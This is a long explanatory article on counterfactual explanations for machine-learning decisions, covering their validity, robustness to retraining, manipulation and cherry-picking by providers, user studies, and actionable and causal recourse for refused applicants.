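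An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model predicts the new class without support from any training case. To find such regions, Laugel and colleagues generate random points around an input, keep those the model assigns to the new class, and group points that lie within a distance ε of each other. They then widen the search to see whether each group connects to a training case.

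With a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on criminal recidivism records, 81 percent of the people tested had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. For Boston house prices, the figure was 63 percent with a random forest and 29 percent with a support vector machine. The risk was smaller in practice. When Laugel and colleagues ran three search methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, 94 to 98 percent of the explanations returned for the recidivism data were still justified. The lowest share of justified explanations was 63 percent, on a small data set about irises.

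Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because everything on one side of its straight boundary is connected. The same is true of a linear model of film lists, if a step means adding or removing one film. Sam's shortened list can be connected to the list of any training user whom the model correctly classifies as "not male" by removing the films that count towards "male" from each list, then adding every film in the catalogue that counts against it. No step raises the score, so the prediction stays "not male", and both routes end at the same list. But that list could contain thousands of films, and nobody has watched them all. The test is therefore too lenient for sparse data, because the connecting chain can run through lists that no user could have. Laugel and colleagues also designed their procedure for data with few features, and random points can't fill a neighbourhood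 with thousands of dimensions.

When the input is a list of actions, a more useful check is to look up the real cases most similar to the changed input. If an explanation removes 60 of a user's 64 Likes, this check compares the remaining four with the Likes of real users who have about four. It is a warning sign if there are no close matches, or if most of the close matches belong to the original class. When the input is a text, someone has to read the changed version.

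Reading the counterfactual also helps with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model err, such as a photo with altered pixels that looks the same to a person. Adversarial examples and counterfactuals can come from the same search for a small change that flips the output, and *Counterfactual Training* (2026) cites research showing that the two are equivalent under certain conditions. In an adversarial example, the output changes but the right answer stays the same. Suppose a classifier stops calling a film review positive when "great" becomes "graet", although the review is still positive. This adversarial example is also a valid counterfactual. It shows a developer that spelling mistakes can mislead the classifier, but it gives the reviewer almost no information about why the review counted as positive.

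Early experiments by Laugel and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples pass the test for justification, so that test is unlikely to catch these cases. If many explanations turn out to be adversarial examples, the model itself probably needs improving. According to *Counterfactual Training*, models that resist adversarial examples tend to give more meaningful counterfactuals.

### Looking for the other explanations

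In the section on search, the user with five films had three irreducible explanations: {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. All three are true, but someone who wants to avoid mentioning film 1, which has the largest weight, can show only the third.

Real decisions can have far more counterfactual explanations. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 for each person in German Credit, a data set with 20 features per applicant. Martens and Provost showed with adult web pages that a text classification can also have many.

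Brughmans and colleagues tested how much freedom this gives to whoever picks the explanation. They ran ten counterfactual methods on 40 tabular data sets and measured the share of features missing from at least one method's explanation of a decision. With a random forest, the share averaged 99.6 percent, so a provider could hide almost any single feature by switching methods. Hiding one feature is easier than this measure suggests, because most explanations name only a few features. The result also does not show that a provider could avoid several sensitive features at once.

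In the example of the widow, one of the ten methods found no counterfactual, six changed her sex or race, and three changed neither. Two of those three changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. A provider could show one of these and say nothing about race. But two of the six explanations that changed her sex or race also raised her capital gains to $8,614. That was enough by itself to change the prediction, so the change of race in those two was unnecessary. Some of the disagreement between methods would therefore disappear if everyone first checked whether part of each change was enough.

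Listing every explanation is rarely possible, but someone worried about a particular feature can run the search with only that feature allowed to change, and again with a few others allowed to change alongside it. For a list of Likes, trying all the small sets is also feasible. A list of 83 Likes has 83 single Likes and 3,403 pairs, so 3,486 runs find every explanation of one or two Likes.

Having many explanations isn't always a problem. Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) makes a similar point about data scientists who are debugging their own company's model and have no reason to hide anything.

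### Retraining the model

Companies retrain their models, and an explanation that was valid in March may not be valid in June. Take the five-film example again, where the model predicts "male" at a score of 0 or more. Suppose retraining raises the weight of one film by 0.15 and leaves everything else as it was:

| Films removed | Films left | Score after removal | If film 2 rises to 0.85 | If film 1 rises to 1.05 |
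|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3, 4, 5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| {1, 3} | 2, 4, 5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 1, 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

If film 2 gains weight, removing films 1 and 3 no longer changes the prediction, while removing films 1 and 2 still does. The reason is that the score after removal depends only on the intercept *b* and the contributions of the films left on the list *A*:

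$$s(x \setminus E) = b + \sum_{j \in A \setminus E} c_j$$

Once a film is removed, changes to its weight no longer affect the score. Whether an explanation still holds after retraining therefore depends on the remaining films and on how far the score has fallen below the threshold. Suppose retraining can move the intercept and each weight by up to δ. With *r* films left, the score can rise by at most (*r* + 1)δ. The explanation {1, 2} leaves three films and a score 0.4 below the threshold, so it holds for any δ below 0.1. The explanation {1, 3} also leaves three films, but the score is only 0.1 below the threshold, so it is guaranteed to hold only for δ below 0.025.

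For someone with 83 Likes and a three-Like explanation, 80 Likes remain and the score could rise by as much as 81δ. This is a worst case, because changes in different weights usually cancel out to some extent, but a long history does leave more Likes whose weights retraining can change. A larger margin helps, so Ramon and colleagues' tie-break, which favours the larger drop in score, is useful here too. They treat that drop as a rough measure of confidence in the explanation.

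*Robust* counterfactuals are meant to stay valid when the model changes. *RobustX* (2025), a software library for producing them, contrasts a counterfactual exactly on the decision boundary with one deeper inside the new class. A slight shift of the boundary can invalidate the first.

The most thorough comparison is the 2026 benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba. They trained five neural networks on each of four tabular data sets and generated counterfactuals with six robust methods and two ordinary ones. They also made 200 changed versions of each network, for example by retraining from a different random start, resampling the training data, flipping some labels or changing the architecture. The table shows the share of valid counterfactuals that still worked on the changed versions, followed by the counterfactuals' average distance from the original input.

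| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Home credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues (ordinary) | 68%, 1.16 | 59%, 0.45 | 52%, 0.44 |
| Nearest training case (ordinary) | 95%, 1.55 | 86%, 1.20 | 83%, 0.86 |
| APΔS | 59%, 0.69 | 84%, 0.28 | 95%, 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97%, 1.86 | 99%, 1.13 | 98%, 0.92 |
| RobX (balanced setting) | 99.9%, 1.92 | 100%, 1.36 | 100%, 0.96 |

On the credit data, almost half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method stopped working after the model changed. Yet resampling the training data, the kind of change with the largest effect, altered only 4.9 percent of test predictions on average across the four data sets. Most ordinary cases lie well away from the decision boundary, but this method looks for inputs right next to it.

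Whether a counterfactual remains valid also depends on how the model changes. APΔS has a statistical guarantee against small random shifts in the network's parameters, and on the breast cancer data 94 percent of its counterfactuals remained valid after such shifts. Only 11 percent remained valid after the network was retrained from a different random start. The guarantee doesn't cover retraining, so a buyer who saw only the 94 percent figure would be badly misled.

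Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that more robust counterfactuals lie further from the original. This holds for the most reliable methods, such as RobX, which moves a counterfactual towards a real training case until the model's output is stable across 1,000 slightly altered copies of it. But on three of the four data sets, APΔS produced counterfactuals that were closer to the original than those from Wachter and colleagues' method and remained valid more often, so some of the fragility of ordinary counterfactuals can be avoided without adding distance.

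The benchmark tests only numeric features, not text. Its exact percentages shouldn't be applied to lists of Likes, where removing one item is a large change that may move the score well past the threshold. The general lesson about margins still applies, as the film example shows. RobX's noise has no direct equivalent for yes-or-no data. One could instead randomly drop or add a few of the remaining actions and check whether the new decision holds, but nobody seems to have tested this.

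Other recent methods replace the single model with a group of models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a set of plausible models and lets the user choose the minimum average probability they must give the new class. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work on random forests that treats validity as the probability that a counterfactual still works when the forest is randomly retrained.

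The same idea gives a test for any kind of data, which is to train several models on random resamples of the training data and run each explanation through all of them. BetaRCE uses 32 such models. If an explanation works on all 32, one can say with 95 percent confidence that it would work on at least 91 percent of models retrained in that way. It also helps to run the original input through them, since a retrained model may already give it a different decision.

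Replacing the model with another type of model is a harsher test. For a typical applicant in the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a gradient boosted tree also worked for logistic regression. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) points out that when equally accurate models disagree like this, it isn't obvious which counterfactual to give.

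Making an explanation more robust can conflict with keeping it irreducible. Removing films 1, 2 and 3 lowers the score to −0.8, which leaves a wide margin, but film 3 wasn't needed to change the original decision. It is best to separate explaining a past decision from relying on the explanation later. An irreducible set explains the old model's decision, and retraining doesn't make it false, but someone who wants to rely on the explanation later needs the larger margin.

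### Asking who chose the explanation

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still mislead if its producer intends it to. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power, because someone has to choose which features to mention.

A model can also be trained so that its counterfactuals hide unfair treatment. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) imagine an auditor who uses counterfactuals to compare two groups. If women have to change much more than men to get a loan, the model looks unfair. They trained neural networks that pass this audit while favouring one group. The ordinary search finds equally distant counterfactuals for both groups, but a search that starts from a very slightly altered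 input finds much closer ones for the favoured group.

In one test, a model predicted violent crime in American communities. Before the slight alteration, the average distance was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for the others, which looks fair. After it, the figure for the others fell to 1.8. The model was almost as accurate as one that hadn't been manipulated, at 80.9 percent compared with 81.2. Over eight combinations of data and search method, the hidden advantage ranged from 1.8 to 20 times. It was less well hidden with a search method called DiCE. The distance for majority-Black communities was 16 percent greater than for the others even before the alteration, which an auditor might have noticed.

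Re-running the changed input doesn't reveal this trick, because the distant counterfactuals are valid even though closer ones exist. The failure appears as instability, where a tiny change to the input leads to a very different explanation. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) had already listed stability among the properties to look for. An auditor should therefore repeat the search from several slightly altered starting points and keep the closest result. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point, the advantage in the crime test shrank from 20 times to 1.2 times. Smaller models and fewer features also made the manipulation harder.

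These attacks work on searches that improve a score step by step and can get stuck at a poor solution. The attacker must also know which search the auditor will use. All the tests used neural networks and tabular data. SEDC doesn't search through continuous values, and a Like can't be changed slightly in the way an applicant's age can. But SEDC can also get stuck, as it did with the model that responds to either of two films, and someone could perhaps design a model to exploit this. For short lists, trying every small set of Likes prevents the problem.

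Bordt and colleagues argue that after-the-fact explanations are unsuitable for holding an unwilling provider to account. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and often the data it draws on. Each of these choices can change the explanation, and there is no single true reason to compare the result with. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that is hardest to contest without doing anything an outsider could call wrong.

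Part of this argument is too strong for counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a definite claim that one run of the model can refute, whereas nobody can say which of two SHAP rankings is correct. The remaining danger is selection, where a provider tells the truth about film 3 to avoid talking about film 1.

### Limiting the provider's choices

One option is to require providers to publish the rule they use to choose explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation that isn't the best one under that rule.

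They show how easily a provider can get around this. In their invented example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are two of her counterfactuals:

| Changes that lead to approval | Number of changes | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank has to give the counterfactual with the fewest changes, it must reveal that gender mattered. If it looks at the results first and then says that it always gives the closest counterfactual, it can show the second one instead. Both rules are standard, and a reader can't tell from the explanation that the bank chose its rule after seeing the results.

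Hinns and colleagues also tried this on census data, with a provider who secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider's stated rule was to minimise distance, an auditor who reran the whole procedure could detect the deception. When the rule was to make the fewest changes, the deception was detectable in only 8 of the first 100 cases, and in none of the first ten, because so many explanations tied. Comparing the quality of the explanations didn't help either, because in 25 of 100 paired runs the search that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one. The search method stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so chance has a large influence on the result.

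The rule therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, along with the random seeds, the computing budget and the tie-breaking method. Hinns and colleagues want regulators to set such rules for whole sectors, such as banking. Even then, rerunning the procedure can show that the explanation follows the stated rule, but not that the provider never tried other rules. SEDC on a list of words or Likes gives the provider fewer alternatives to try, since it involves chance only when scores tie. But its user still sets the replacement values and any costs, so the rule has to specify those too.

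Showing several explanations helps only if the provider doesn't choose which ones. A bank with 100 valid counterfactuals can easily show five that don't mention gender. A list of every counterfactual up to a fixed size is much harder to manipulate, and for sparse data it can be practical to compute, as the 3,486 runs above show.

The strongest reply is to let an outsider query the model. An examiner could submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender and count how often the decision changes. Bordt and colleagues even say that the provider's explanations are useless once an examiner can do this. That may be right for an examiner looking for discrimination, but a refused applicant wants to know about one decision and is unlikely to design a series of tests. The examiner's paired applications are also counterfactuals, and Bordt and colleagues note that such tests can resemble explanation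 methods. For them, the important difference is that the examiner designs the tests instead of the bank.

An outsider with no access to the model can do little to check an explanation. Customers gain little by pooling their explanations, because almost any collection is consistent with some model and some rule, as Hinns and colleagues show. Pooling can help when the provider claims to use a simple model. If a bank says its model is linear, but its explanations imply that being male helps applicants with low incomes and hurts those with high incomes, the explanations contradict the bank's claim, because no linear model of income and gender could have produced them.

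## Presenting the explanation to people

A counterfactual can pass every check and still not help the person who reads it, and few researchers have tested for this. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only about 7 percent of papers on counterfactual explanations compared methods by testing them on people.

Most of the experiments below concern loans, house prices or an invented game. The few that involve text or browsing records either test explanations other than counterfactuals or measure only which explanations people like. What an experiment measures matters because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them decide, or may decide better without being able to predict the model's output.

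### Better decisions without better understanding

In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) had 161 people play a game about feeding a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six of each of five plants, and a model made the pack grow or shrink. One plant helped, but only alongside a small amount of another, which players had to discover. After every second round, one group saw a menu similar to their own that would have worked better (an *upward* counterfactual). Another saw one that would have worked worse (a *downward* counterfactual), a third saw one of each, and a fourth got no explanation.

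The upward group was significantly ahead of the group without explanations from the fourth round, and ahead of both other groups from the eighth. The downward group never did significantly better than the group without explanations. But an upward counterfactual is a better menu, so players could copy it without learning the rule. When asked afterwards which plants mattered, the upward group got 6.6 of 10 judgements right on average, the downward group 5.2 and the group without explanations 6.7. The score for the group without explanations may be too high, because Kuhl and colleagues left out "I do not know" answers, which were common in that group. Even so, the quiz provides no evidence that upward counterfactuals taught people more than playing the game did.

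Some decisions also have no better or worse outcome. The sender of a blocked email would prefer a different outcome, but for Sam, "not male" is neither better nor worse than "male".

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of predictions about loan applications, using a Dutch lender's process records. Each of 179 participants judged four cases before and after seeing an explanation. The model was right about only two of the four. Everyone saw the same model, but some participants read that it was 96 percent accurate and others that it was 63 percent.

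| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Correct decisions out of 4, before → after | Agreement with the model out of 4, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Feature weights | 2.14 → 2.21 | 3.17 → 2.90 |
| | If-then rule | 2.27 → 2.23 | 3.13 → 3.30 |
| | Counterfactual | 1.70 → 1.85 | 3.59 → 3.41 |
| 63% | Feature weights | 2.13 → 2.45 | 3.42 → 3.16 |
| | If-then rule | 2.39 → 2.52 | 3.29 → 3.23 |
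| | Counterfactual | 2.39 → 2.84 | 3.16 → 3.48 |

Counterfactuals were the only explanation style with a significant gain, an average of 0.31 more correct decisions. When Chae and colleagues analysed the two accuracy levels separately, the gain was significant only at 63 percent accuracy. The final figures for that group, an average of 3.48 agreements with the model and 2.84 correct decisions, are inconsistent. Only two of the model's predictions were correct, so participants who agreed with it 3.48 times on average must have followed at least 1.48 wrong ones, which leaves at most 2.52 correct decisions. The experiment also had no group that decided twice without an explanation, so some of the gain may come from having a second look.

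The evidence that people followed wrong advice is clearer. Before seeing the explanations, every group agreed with more than three of the four predictions on average, so each must have accepted at least one wrong prediction. Afterwards, five of the six groups still agreed with more than three. Counterfactuals received the lowest satisfaction ratings and if-then rules the highest.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) found no significant benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. The 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. One group got no explanation and one got SHAP weights. A third saw a single changed house for which the model's estimate would have been €50,000 lower, and a fourth saw ranges of values that would have had the same effect.

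Ranges seem to have helped people use the model's estimate but not predict it. When participants could see the estimate, only the group given ranges came significantly closer to the true price than the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, though they call ranges clearly superior. When participants had to predict the estimate themselves, no group did significantly better than the others.

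People who had seen ranges also left more of the later estimates to the model, provided they could see all the features. This was reasonable, since the model usually made smaller errors than they did. Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, so the same explanations might also have made people follow an inaccurate model.

A Like is either present or absent, so it can't have a range. The closest equivalent is probably a list of alternatives, such as five pages, any one of which would have been enough.

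### Predicting the model on a changed input

Röber and colleagues' prediction task is close to a test called *counterfactual simulatability*, in which a reader sees an input, the model's output and a changed input, and predicts the output for the changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version where the reader predicts first without an explanation and then with one. The gain in accuracy shows how much the explanation helped. "Counterfactual" here refers to the changed input, and the explanation can be of any kind.

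To check whether a reader has understood the explanation in Sam's case, a tester could ask what the model would predict if only *Die Hard* and *Taxi Driver* were removed. If the three-film explanation is irreducible, the correct answer is still "male". The tester could then ask about a different user's films to find out whether the reader has learned anything about the model beyond Sam's case.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the two-phase test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be followed by one about a sports car. The explanations were GPT-4's own accounts of its reasoning, not counterfactuals.

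With the explanations, people's accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gains in accuracy also depended on the type of follow-up question. When language models had written the questions freely, accuracy changed by −2, 0 or +1 percentage points, depending on the model, although Hong and Roth write that explanations consistently improve accuracy.

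Participants also gave reasons for their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the follow-up question, and could mislead when they contained a convincing but irrelevant detail. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police officers to be dangerous.

An earlier study, Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), tested five explanation methods with people on text and tabular data and also found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped people predict the model's output on changed inputs. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

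Using language models as the readers makes larger tests possible. Mayne and colleagues used five models to predict the answers of 18 others on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. They divide the gain by the largest gain possible, where *a*₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ the accuracy with it:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

The models' explanations of their own answers gave gains of 11 to 37 percent. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's participants gained about 5 percent, although on a different task. In roughly 5 to 15 percent of Mayne and colleagues' cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

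Results from testing explanations on language models may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the predictions of two language models by about 15 and 31 percentage points, far more than they helped people. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. The effect can also depend on which model reads the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from their trained models helped weaker reader models but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

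### What people prefer and what the measures reward

Search methods usually look for the closest counterfactual, but people may not prefer it. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented loan refusals. In a pilot study, 20 people repeatedly chose between two sets of changes that would have led to approval, and they chose the closer set 63.81 percent of the time.

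That rate applies only to the pairs Choudhury and colleagues had selected, in which plain distance disagreed with their own weighted distance. The weights were meant to reflect how hard each feature is to change, but the weighted distance predicted people's choices less well than plain distance did. One participant, for instance, would rather have moved to a government job than borrowed less.

The main study learned a separate weight for each feature and each person. It measured the distance to an option by taking each change as a share of the feature's range, multiplying it by that weight and adding up the results. Of 43 people recruited, 41 completed two interviews of about an hour each. Participants' choices in the first interview set their weights. In the second, they preferred the option that was closer by their own weights 80.2 percent of the time. This is the study's best evidence,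 because the weights came from earlier choices. Participants also rejected changes beyond certain limits, such as an income rise of more than 20 percent. They didn't care whether the amounts were rounded.

Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a model that discards options beyond a person's limits, then picks the closest remaining option using that person's weights. Its reported accuracy was 84.4 percent, but on only 32 predictions, 27 of them correct. The other 337 scenarios didn't leave two acceptable options to choose between. The limits also came from the same interviews as the choices it predicted, so the model needs testing on new people.

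*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard measures with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, six of the measures, including distance and the number of changes, had almost no correlation with overall quality ratings. The seventh, which measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to its new class than to any other, had a correlation of 0.31. Combining the measures didn't reliably predict the ratings. Each data set had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, so the study could have missed moderate relationships within a single data set.

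For mushrooms, the number of changes and the distance did correlate negatively with some ratings. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless they reversed it before calculating the correlations, the results mean people preferred larger changes.

Delaney and colleagues asked people to create their own counterfactuals by altering drawings that a classifier had mislabelled. People made larger edits than necessary, moving the drawing towards a typical example of the other class. Neither this result nor the high ratings for large rewrites in *iFlip* (2026) shows that people learn more from larger edits.

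### Choosing a form for words and actions

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) showed 216 people adverts that fictional users had received because of their browsing history, and asked which explanation the user would prefer. Respondents favoured a ranked list of the sites that had contributed to the decision to show the advert over a counterfactual. They also preferred explanations with six items to those with three, and categories such as "sports websites" to individual sites.

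In a second study, 960 people judged explanations of loan decisions. They preferred rankings to counterfactuals when the lender had approved the loan, but had no clear preference when it had refused. They also preferred specific features to categories. Both studies measured only preferences, and respondents were choosing on behalf of someone else. The results are a reason to offer counterfactuals mainly for unwelcome decisions, but they are not evidence that rankings explain adverts better.

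The preference for six items is also hard to satisfy with counterfactuals. If removing three sites is enough to change the decision, adding three more means the explanation is no longer irreducible. It would be better to show a second set of three, if there is one, and say that removing either set would have changed the decision.

The form should preserve what the search found:

| Form | Example | Main risk |
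|---|---|---|
| List of items | Without *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible*, the model would not have predicted "male". | The reader may think that removing any one film would have been enough |
| Before-and-after text | "I was never bored, and the ending is great" becomes "I was often bored, and the ending is great", and the classification changes from positive to negative. | The reader may miss a small edit in a long text |
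| Written account | The prediction depended on several action films. | The description may not match the films that the search removed |

A list suits short sets of Likes or films. For text, showing the original and the edited version makes clear when an edit has reversed the meaning. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) puts both versions into one sentence, saying that changing the first text to the second would have changed the classification. Highlighting the changed words also helps, and Liedeker and colleagues did this for changed features in their tables. The experiments give little guidance on layout. Röber and colleagues showed explanations as sentences, tables or graphics, and their main result stayed the same when they controlled for format.

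### Turning a set of films into a sentence

A written account is most useful when the set is too long to read. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, November 2026) used seven methods to find films whose removal from a MovieLens user's history would push the top recommendation out of the top five. The sets contained 10 to 21 films on average, depending on the method. A language model then summarised each set in a phrase to follow "Because you watched", such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s".

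To keep the phrase true to the set, they gave the language model up to 20 films from the set and up to 20 from the rest of the user's history. It saw only genres and release years, so that it couldn't draw on what it knew about the titles. They then scored each phrase *T* in two ways, where *C* is a sample of the removed films, *R* is a sample of the remaining ones and *m* measures how well the phrase fits a film:

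$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} m(T, i)$$

$$\text{informativeness} = \text{correctness} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} m(T, j)$$

The second score, informativeness, is lower for vague phrases. "Films you have watched" would fit every film in the set and every other film in the history, so it would score zero. Cahlik and colleagues trained the language models to prefer phrases that scored well on both measures and read naturally. For the final test, they used separate classifiers trained on human judgements. These classifiers were right about whether a phrase fitted a film 92 percent of the time.

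Training improved most of the scores, but average correctness still ranged from only 0.32 to 0.52. Informativeness ranged from 0.08 to 0.22. Three of the published examples show what such scores mean:

| Phrase after "Because you watched" | Removed films it fits | Remaining films it fits |
|---|---|---|
| drama films from 1960s to 1990s | 50% | 10% |
| comedy and drama films from 1990s | 53% | 45% |
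| comedy films from 1980s and 1990s | 25% | 45% |

The last phrase fits the films that stayed in the history better than it fits the ones whose removal changed the recommendation. Cahlik and colleagues conclude that their summaries make counterfactuals more accessible without losing their grounding. Scores like these don't support the claim about grounding, and they didn't test whether readers understood the recommendations better.

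They also didn't test the phrases as counterfactuals, which would mean removing every film that fits a phrase and running the recommender again. If the recommendation stays in the top five, the phrase fails as an explanation, even if it reads well. If the recommendation drops out, the phrase describes a valid counterfactual, though probably not the smallest one. Either way, the summary should appear with the exact list of films the search removed.

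## Using the explanation to change the outcome

Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had spent less on travel last year. This explanation describes the record the bank had on the day of the decision, though the applicant may take it as advice. The applicant can't undo last year's trips, although some behavioural data can be changed, for example by withdrawing a Like. Travelling less from now on will also change other things, such as savings, and the bank may have retrained its model before the applicant reapplies.

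*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates *recourse*, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting a past one. According to *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), an explanation of a refusal can differ considerably from a recommendation for next time.

### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search only for changes that the person could actually make. For a person with record *x*, they look for the action *a* that solves

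$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = \text{approved}, \quad a \in A(x)$$

*A(x)* is the set of actions open to this person. It excludes becoming younger, losing a degree or holding half a credit card. The cost represents effort, and the paper's formula for advice assigns a higher cost to moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income than from the 50th to the 55th. For a linear model, a standard solver finds the lowest-cost action that changes the outcome, or proves that none exists. This took under a tenth of a second in the paper's tests.

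One of their models predicts credit card defaults from the records of 30,000 people, mostly their spending and payments. For one person whom the model refused, the program listed five ways to get approved:

| | Latest payment | Months with a zero balance, out of six | Months with low spending, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current record | $0 | 1 | 6 |
| Option 1 | $790 | 1 | 6 |
| Option 2 | $0 | 4 | 6 |
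| Option 3 | $515 | 2 | 6 |
| Option 4 | $775 | 1 | 5 |
| Option 5 | $500 | 2 | 5 |

An extra month with a zero balance reduces the payment needed by $275, while a month of higher spending reduces it by only $15. Option 2 takes at least three months, or four if the zero-balance month already on the record drops out of the six-month window in the meantime.

The same program can check whether a model leaves anyone with no way to change its decision. When Ustun and colleagues made the model rely on fewer features, its accuracy hardly changed, but some people could no longer get approved whatever they did. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. The researchers suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults.

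An action can be possible but not sensible. In another of their experiments, the changes listed for a 28-year-old include making one payment 60 to 89 days late, up from none.

### Counting what else an action changes

The table presents its three columns as if each could change separately. But if the person owes exactly $515, paying it would also bring the balance to zero. Option 3 would then require only one action, and the $790 in option 1 would be more than necessary. A month of higher spending could have the opposite effect, because it adds to the balance the person has to pay off.

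Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, include such effects in the search. Their method, *causal recourse*, looks for the cheapest action after working out how it would change the rest of the record. If *g* predicts a feature from its causes, then a feature that the person doesn't change directly gets the value

$$x_i' = x_i + g(\text{causes after}) - g(\text{causes before})$$

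In their example, a bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The ordinary counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in this invented world save 30 percent of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also increases savings by $3,000, and the two together are just enough. (The applicant still needs time to save the money.)

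Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect any others. They also compared advice that ignored these side effects with advice from a causal method that accounted for them, using 50 people in the German Credit data. The advice that ignored side effects required 39 percent more effort on average with logistic regression and 65 percent more with a decision tree. It would have made a 32-year-old man wait six years, whereas the causal method suggested applying the following year for $800 less credit.

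The causal method could not have done worse in this comparison, because Karimi and colleagues treated their own estimates of the causal effects as correct. The percentages measure how much effort the method would save if those estimates were right. Estimating such effects for thousands of pages or products would be much harder than for the four features in this test.

### Assumptions behind the advice

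Barocas and colleagues had already made several of these points, along with others that a causal model doesn't fix. They observe that an applicant told to "increase your income" still has to choose how, for example by changing jobs, working longer hours or waiting for a raise. A new job resets the length of employment, which the model may also use, so the bank could refuse the applicant again despite the higher income. If the explanation leaves out length of employment, the applicant has no warning of this. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their lists and suggest adding the features that must not change.

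This objection is stronger for purchases and page visits, which depend on each other and on everything else a person does, than for Likes, because withdrawing a Like changes only one feature.

Barocas and colleagues also object to measuring effort by how much a feature varies in the training data. In one lender's data, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in another's to $10,000, but neither figure shows what is hard for a particular applicant. To find that out, a lender would have to learn about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since advice meant to give people more control would require intruding on their privacy. Letting applicants try out changes avoids the intrusion, but with enough trials someone could reconstruct the model, which few lenders would accept.

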